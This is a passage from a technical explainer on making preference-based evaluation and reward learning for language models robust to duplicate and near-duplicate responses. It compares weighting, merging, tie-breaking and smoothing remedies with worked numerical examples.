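The third row matters because a company also gets data from private testing. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Replacing Elo-style ratings with a maximal lottery therefore wouldn't have solved the problem that Singh and colleagues describe. If the company withdraws the losing variants, the lottery excludes them and uses the inflated margins of the one that remains. If the company leaves all 27 variants on the site, sampling error gives them extra chances to beat a rival, as it did for the copies of the river metaphor.

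Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score may not be enough. In the model Hays and colleagues analyse, every submission stays public and clones still help their producer, because it benefits from having the top-ranked model and loses nothing if its other models rank lower.

Hays and colleagues propose that each producer rank its own models before seeing the results of the votes. If the fitted ratings contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their ratings. Suppose a company submits two identical models and ranks the first above the second. If the first gets the higher rating, both models keep their ratings. If the second does, both receive the first model's rating. Either way, the company's best rating is the one the first model earned, so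 it gains nothing by submitting the second. Votes on comparisons with the clone can still affect the fit slightly, so they claim only approximate robustness.

### Why responses are harder to test

A developer who samples eight responses to each of 10,000 prompts has 280,000 pairs to compare. If the 37,109 LMArena votes were spread over those pairs, about seven in eight pairs would have no votes. A maximal lottery for each prompt would then have to use a preference model's predictions, and leaderboard evidence doesn't show how accurate those predictions are.

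The Diplomacy data in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* are closer to this situation. They record 31,049 games of a seven-player board game among 52,958 people, who played about four games each on average. Fewer than 0.05% of the possible pairs of people played each other. Copeland's rule predicted the results of held-out games better than Elo, and Borda's rule predicted them worse. A maximal lottery would need a margin matrix with 2.8 billion entries, nearly all of them for pairs with no data.

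Votes on models also average over prompts, which can hide differences that matter for responses. Suppose model A beats a rival 70% of the time on coding prompts and model B beats it 30% of the time, while on writing prompts the figures are reversed. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, A and B have the same overall margin against the rival. They could be exact clones on a leaderboard even though their answers to any particular prompt are far from being clones.

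## Weighting, merging and other remedies for near-duplicates

A developer who can't tell which responses are clones can still limit their effect by giving similar responses less weight, merging them before choosing, or smoothing the final lottery. Weighting suits reward models, which learn from average win rates, but it has no effect on an unregularised maximal lottery.

### Weighting by share of the response space

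Procaccia and colleagues change the Bradley–Terry fit so that a response counts for less when there are others like it. They treat each response as a point in a space S of possible responses. The weight w(y) is the share of S that lies closer to y than to any other sampled response, with ties split equally, so the weights add up to one. The weighted fit chooses the rewards r that minimise

−Σ_x Σ_y w(x) w(y) P(x over y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ_x w(x) r(x)²,

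where λ sets the penalty on large rewards. Apart from that penalty, this is the usual loss with w in place of the candidate distribution D. The fit therefore ranks responses by their weighted average win rate, Σ_y w(y) P(x over y). In the earlier example, an exact duplicate of c lifted b above a. If a, b and c start with equal weights, the two copies of c now share a third, and a keeps its lead of 0.550 to 0.533.

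Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a unit square and responses at three of its corners. The corner (1,0) is nearest to a quarter of the square. The other two each get a quarter plus half of the empty corner's quarter. They then add a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1):

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1,0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1,1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
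| (0.9,1) | – | 0.395 |

The original keeps only a strip 0.05 wide and 0.5 high, because everything to the left of that strip is closer to the newcomer. The pair's combined weight is 0.420, compared with 0.375 for the original before the newcomer was added. As the newcomer moves closer to the corner, the pair's combined weight approaches 0.375 and the other two weights return to their old values.

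The main theorem states that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, given the Lipschitz assumption about annotators' rewards and data whose win rates equal the true ones. Part of the reason is easy to see. At the minimum, each response satisfies

Σ_y w(y) P(x over y) = λ r(x) + Σ_y w(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The right-hand side rises with r(x) at a rate of at least λ. If x and x′ are ε apart, their left-hand sides differ by at most Kε/4, where K is the Lipschitz constant. Their rewards therefore differ by at most Kε/(4λ), whatever their weights. The pair's total weight and win rates stay nearly the same, so the other rewards do too. In the proof, the required distance depends on the candidate set, but Halpern and colleagues restate the theorem with one distance for all candidate sets.

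### Choosing the reference space

The weighted objective approximates the fit a developer would get by comparing every response in S, using the nearest sampled response in place of each missing one. In effect, it therefore draws opponents uniformly from S rather than from the generating policy. The choice of S can determine which response wins.

Suppose responses lie on a line, with a at 0.2, b at 0.3 and c at 0.8, and the same win rates as before. If S runs from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and b leads a by 0.565 to 0.553. If S ends at 0.9 instead, c's weight drops to 0.39 and a leads b by 0.553 to 0.550, even though the responses and the annotators' preferences are the same.

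High-dimensional embeddings make the choice harder. In the Paris case study, where the weighted fit kept the topics' average rewards stable, Procaccia and colleagues reduced each embedding to 1,500 coordinates and took S to be the unit cube. They estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points and finding the nearest response to each. With 1,000 comparisons of freshly generated pairs, there are about 2,000 responses, or an average of about 50 points per response.

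If the cube's coordinates run from 0 to 1, as in the square, a random point is typically about 22 units from the origin. OpenAI's embeddings have length one, so no two responses are more than 2 units apart. Almost all the random points are therefore far from every response, and few correspond to anything a model would write. A response's weight depends partly on whether its vector points towards the cube, which is unrelated to how many similar responses there are.

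Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the cube may contain many unreasonable answers. They also tried a space in which every coordinate is within a factor of two of an observed one, and romance remained the top topic with and without the clones. This is reassuring, but the second space depends on which responses the developer sampled, while the theorem assumes a fixed space. Halpern and colleagues conclude that weighting replaces the task of detecting duplicates with that of specifying when responses count as close.

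### Clone-proof weights in metric spaces

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, ask what any such weighting should satisfy. They had benchmarks in mind, where several similar tasks can dominate an average score, but their theory covers any finite set of points with distances between them. Every point must have positive weight, and the weights must also meet these conditions:

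- If rearranging the points leaves all distances unchanged, points that trade places have equal weights (symmetry).
- Moving each point slightly changes each weight only slightly (continuity).
- Two points that are very close have nearly equal weights, and adding a near-copy of a point hardly affects the weights of points more than some distance α away (clone-proofness).

Their construction works like a local election. Fix a radius r. Every location in the space within r of at least one response is a voter, and it divides its vote equally among all the responses within r. A response's weight is its share of the total vote:

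w(x) = (1/V) ∫ dz / n(z),

where z ranges over the ball of radius r around x, n(z) is the number of responses within r of z, and V is the volume that all the balls cover together. Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that in Euclidean space these weights satisfy every condition, with α equal to 2r. Averaging the weights over several radii preserves this.

With r = 0.4, the three corner responses in the square example each have a weight of one third. Adding the near-copy changes the weights to 0.317 for each of the other two corners and 0.183 for each member of the pair. The main difference from the nearest-share weights is this even split, since nearest-share gave the original 0.025 and its copy 0.395. Under nearest-share, the original's weight shrinks to zero as the copy approaches, then jumps to 0.1875 when the two coincide. Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to this jump, but it does not harm a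 weighted Borda score, because the two responses have almost the same win rates as opponents and only their total weight matters.

For Borda scores, a more relevant condition is that a group of near-copies should have nearly the same total weight as a single representative. Berriaud and Wattenhofer rejected this condition because it conflicts with equal treatment of near-copies. Suppose one response is far from three others that are close together. By symmetry, the three should share half the weight. If they form an equilateral triangle, each gets 1/6. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count as one response, so the third gets 1/4 and they get 1/8 each. Both arrangements can shrink until all three responses are almost identical, so near-copies can end up with very different weights.

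Local voting does not preserve each group's total weight. Suppose two responses lie a distance r apart on a line and each has half the weight. Adding an exact copy of the second reduces the first's weight to 0.44, because the copy also takes votes from the locations that both originals share. A response therefore loses some weight when a moderately similar one is duplicated. The nearest-share weights avoid this problem because a location clearly closer to one group than to any other stays with that group, however many members the group has. For reward learning, they are probably the better choice if the developer can choose a reasonable S.

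High dimension is a problem for local voting too. In 1,500 dimensions, two balls of radius r whose centres are r/10 apart share only about 5% of their volume, so the two responses would hardly count as similar. For two paraphrases to share half the volume of their balls, r must be about 29 times the distance between them. The guarantee for distant responses then applies only beyond 57 times that distance, and the sample may contain no responses that far apart. Reducing the embedding to a few dimensions helps, but it may discard a difference that annotators care about.

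Computing the weights exactly is probably infeasible for large sets, so Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate them by random sampling. Their bound requires about 1.8 million sampled points per response to get all eight weights within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The number of points doesn't grow with the dimension, but the computation needed for each point does.

The existence proof covers only Euclidean distance. In other spaces, the construction can violate symmetry, as Berriaud and Wattenhofer show for grid distances in the plane. They leave open whether any rule that uses only the distances between the points can satisfy all the conditions. Cosine similarity between embeddings converts directly into Euclidean distance, but scores from an entailment classifier generally do not. The theory also takes the distance as given, and none of its conditions involves annotators' preferences.

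### Why weights leave a maximal lottery unchanged

A maximal lottery must have a nonnegative expected margin against each opponent separately, so an opponent with weight 0.001 imposes the same inequality as one with weight 0.5. Weights could affect which comparisons a developer collects, or how a preference model of limited capacity fits them, but they do not change the maximal lottery once the margins are known.

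Adding weights to the game anyway makes matters worse, because it shifts probability toward responses with less weight. Suppose a developer multiplies each margin M(x,y) by w(x) × w(y), as the weighted likelihood does with its terms. If p is a maximal lottery of the original game, the new game has a solution proportional to p(x)/w(x), because each w(x) cancels in the expected margins.

In an example with five exact copies of the river metaphor, one thief and one loan, giving each image a total weight of one third leaves each river copy with weight 1/15. The original lottery gives the thief a probability of 0.6, the loan 0.3 and the rivers 0.1 in total. The weighted game gives the thief 0.43, the loan 0.21 and the rivers 0.36. The weights are meant to neutralise the extra rivers, but they more than triple the rivers' combined probability.

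### Merging: cluster, then choose

Merging treats each group of similar responses as a single alternative. The developer

1. sorts the responses into clusters,
2. estimates the margin between each pair of clusters by pooling comparisons between their members,
3. computes a maximal lottery p over the clusters, and
4. computes a maximal lottery q within each cluster and gives response x in cluster C the probability p(C) × q(x).

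Berker and colleagues call the corresponding procedure for rules without randomisation the composition product. Merging applies the composition-consistency formula to whatever clusters the developer has chosen. If the clusters are exact clones and the margins are exact, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery.

Merging helps when the margins are noisy. Suppose 280 comparisons are spread evenly over the 28 pairs among the eight metaphors for time. Each pair gets ten, so an estimated win rate has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. After merging, there are 100 comparisons between river and thief, 50 between river and loan, and 20 between thief and loan. The standard errors fall to about 5, 7 and 11 points.

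Pooling also removes the advantage that repeated answers gained from sampling noise. When annotators are evenly divided between the thief and the river, five copies of the river have a combined expected share of 1/2 with one pooled margin, instead of 5/6 with separate margins. When 55% prefer the thief and 101 people judge each pair, the thief wins the pooled comparison about 99% of the time, but beats all five rivers separately 43% of the time.

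Procaccia and colleagues also suggest clustering responses for reward learning. Each cluster, or "meta-alternative", would collect more comparisons than a single response does, although some clusters could still be near-clones of each other. They leave the effect of the clustering method on robustness for future work.

Another advantage of merging is that it's easy to explain. Berker and colleagues suggest that candidates and voters may not trust a rule's resistance to clones even when it has been proved. That might be why American parties hold primaries before the few elections that use the single transferable vote, which already resists clones. Merging works much like a primary, except that every annotator votes in both rounds. It's obvious that a sixth river metaphor doesn't affect the contest between images, as long as the software puts it in the right cluster.

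### When merging goes wrong

Similarity can form chains. Suppose the software links any two responses above a similarity threshold and merges all responses connected by links. The model then writes "Time is a river that steals its own banks", which is similar enough to both the river and the thief responses that the software merges all three. Assume that the new response's margins are halfway between those of the other two.

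The pooled river-and-thief cluster beats the loan by 0.25, so the loan's probability falls from 0.3 to zero. Inside the cluster, the thief beats both other metaphors and receives all the probability. The developer now always outputs the thief, although 11 of the 20 annotators prefer the loan to it. Without merging, the original lottery would still be maximal, because its expected margin against the new metaphor is zero.

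Requiring every pair in a cluster to be similar prevents such chains, but the hybrid metaphor must then be grouped with the river metaphor, with the thief metaphor or by itself, and a tiny change in one similarity score can change its group. Berriaud and Wattenhofer make a related criticism of dividing weight equally between "hard" clusters and then within them. They prefer a similarity relation in which x can resemble y, and y can resemble z, without x resembling z.

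Merging responses into a cluster can also hide a real preference. In the airline example, the plain short answer beat the polite response by 0.2, while the version with "obviously" lost to it by 0.3. A similarity threshold would very likely merge the two short responses. Their pooled margin against the polite response is −0.05, so the polite response gets probability 1, even though a majority prefers the plain answer. The pooled margin also depends on how many versions of each wording the model wrote, so duplicates within a cluster can still affect the result.

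Choosing the best wording first and letting it represent the cluster would solve the airline problem if annotators prefer the version without "obviously". But it gives up the pooled data, and it doesn't always help. In the housing example, annotators preferred y to x as a way of recommending renting, but y narrowly lost to the advice to buy, while x narrowly beat it. If y represents the cluster, the developer always recommends buying. Pooling gives an exact tie between renting and buying, which seems a fairer summary of annotators who were almost evenly divided.

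A better test for merging compares margins as well as text. Suppose the margin between any two responses in different clusters is within e of the pooled margin for those clusters. The merged lottery's expected margin against a response in cluster D is then at least −e × (1 − p(D)), because the inner lottery for D has a nonnegative expected margin against every response in D. Annotators therefore prefer the merged lottery's output to any fixed response at least 1/2 − e/2 of the time. A developer could use a preference model to predict the margins and split any cluster whose members' margins differ too much. This protects against bad clusters only to the extent that the model's predictions are accurate.

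### Breaking ties without counting copies

When margins tie exactly, a developer needs a way to choose among the maximal lotteries. Ties are common in small samples. If ten annotators judge a pair and each is equally likely to prefer either response, they split five to five about a quarter of the time.

Nash averaging chooses the solution with the highest Shannon entropy. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this favours clones. If A ties with B and there are b versions of B, the highest-entropy solution gives those versions a combined probability of b/(1 + b). Five river metaphors that tie with one thief metaphor would together get 5/6.

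Their solution is affinity entropy, which takes the similarity between options into account. It is highest when every set of clones has the same total probability, however each set divides it, and removing the clones leaves the maximum unchanged. A simpler function shows how this can work:

H(p) = 1 − Σ_x Σ_y p(x) p(y) k(x,y),

where the similarity k is 1 for identical responses and 0 for unrelated ones. For exact copies, H is one minus the sum of the squared group totals, so equal totals maximise it. If two river metaphors with a similarity of 0.9 tie with a thief unrelated to either, H gives the thief 0.487. Shannon entropy would give it 1/3.

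Liu and colleagues applied their method to ratings of whole models, to reduce the influence of redundant prompts. In one simulation, each new model had to achieve the highest Elo rating so far, and successive models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts. With equilibrium ratings instead, the models kept a more even mix of skills. The simulation supports the general approach but doesn't test the method on responses to a single prompt.

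### Smoothing with similarity weights

Tie-breaking does nothing for near-ties, where the lottery is unique but can change dramatically. A KL penalty can help. Liu and colleagues use one that pulls each player's strategy towards a target that need not be uniform, so that clones don't gain influence. The version for responses below is a derivation, not a published method. It puts clone-proof weights w in place of the reference policy in the earlier equilibrium formula:

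π(y) ∝ w(y) × exp(P(y over π)/t).

In the housing example, suppose the similarity weights give the two rent answers a quarter each and the buy answer a half. With t = 0.1, the probability of recommending buying is:

| Candidate set | Maximal lottery | Smoothed, equal weights | Smoothed, similarity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 0 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| y and z | 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| x, y and z | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

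Smoothing makes the recommendation depend less on which wording the model happened to write. If all responses have equal weight, the advice to buy is still penalised when the advice to rent appears twice. Similarity weights remove most of that effect. As with any KL penalty, the protection is exact only for clones that tie with each other.

The drawback is that clear winners no longer get all the probability. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two equally weighted responses, it gets only 0.73 at this penalty strength. Annotators prefer any fixed response y to the smoothed lottery's output at most 1/2 + t × log(1/w(y)) of the time, since otherwise a player would gain by switching to y despite the penalty. At t = 0.1, this limit is 0.57 for a weight of 0.5. For a weight of 0.025, like that of the original response in the square example, it is 0.87, which is a very weak guarantee. The way near-copies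 divide their weight does matter here, because a better wording with a tiny weight may almost never appear. This is a good reason to prefer local-voting weights for smoothing, even though nearest-share weights suit reward learning better.

As t approaches zero, the smoothed lottery approaches the maximal lottery closest to w in KL divergence, so the formula can also break ties between maximal lotteries. The formula is practical for a finite candidate set, but Nash training would need similarity weights for every text the model could write. A developer could at best approximate these weights, perhaps by fine-tuning the reference policy on a reweighted sample of its own responses.

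### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge exact copies | Repeated text in Borda scores and noisy margins | Annotators judge only the text | Almost nothing, but paraphrases remain |
| Nearest-share weights | Learned rewards that shift with near-copies | Similar text has similar value; a sensible reference space | Many sampled points; very uneven weights among near-copies |
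| Local-voting weights | Unequal treatment of near-copies | Euclidean distance and a suitable radius | Many sampled points; duplicates take weight from moderately similar answers |
| Cluster, then choose | Scarce comparisons and noise that favours repeated answers | Members of a cluster have nearly equal margins | Abrupt changes at cluster boundaries; can lose a Condorcet winner |
| Similarity-aware tie-breaking | Dependence on copies when margins tie exactly | A reliable similarity measure | Some computation; no help with near-ties |
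| Smoothing with similarity weights | Large swings in close contests | Reliable weights and a suitable penalty strength | Less probability for clear winners |

The quality of the similarity measure limits any remedy that uses similarity. A developer can test how much the result depends on the measure by repeating the calculation with a different embedding, threshold or reference space, which needs no new annotations. If the preferred answer changes, the choice of geometry determines a result that the developer meant to leave to the annotators.
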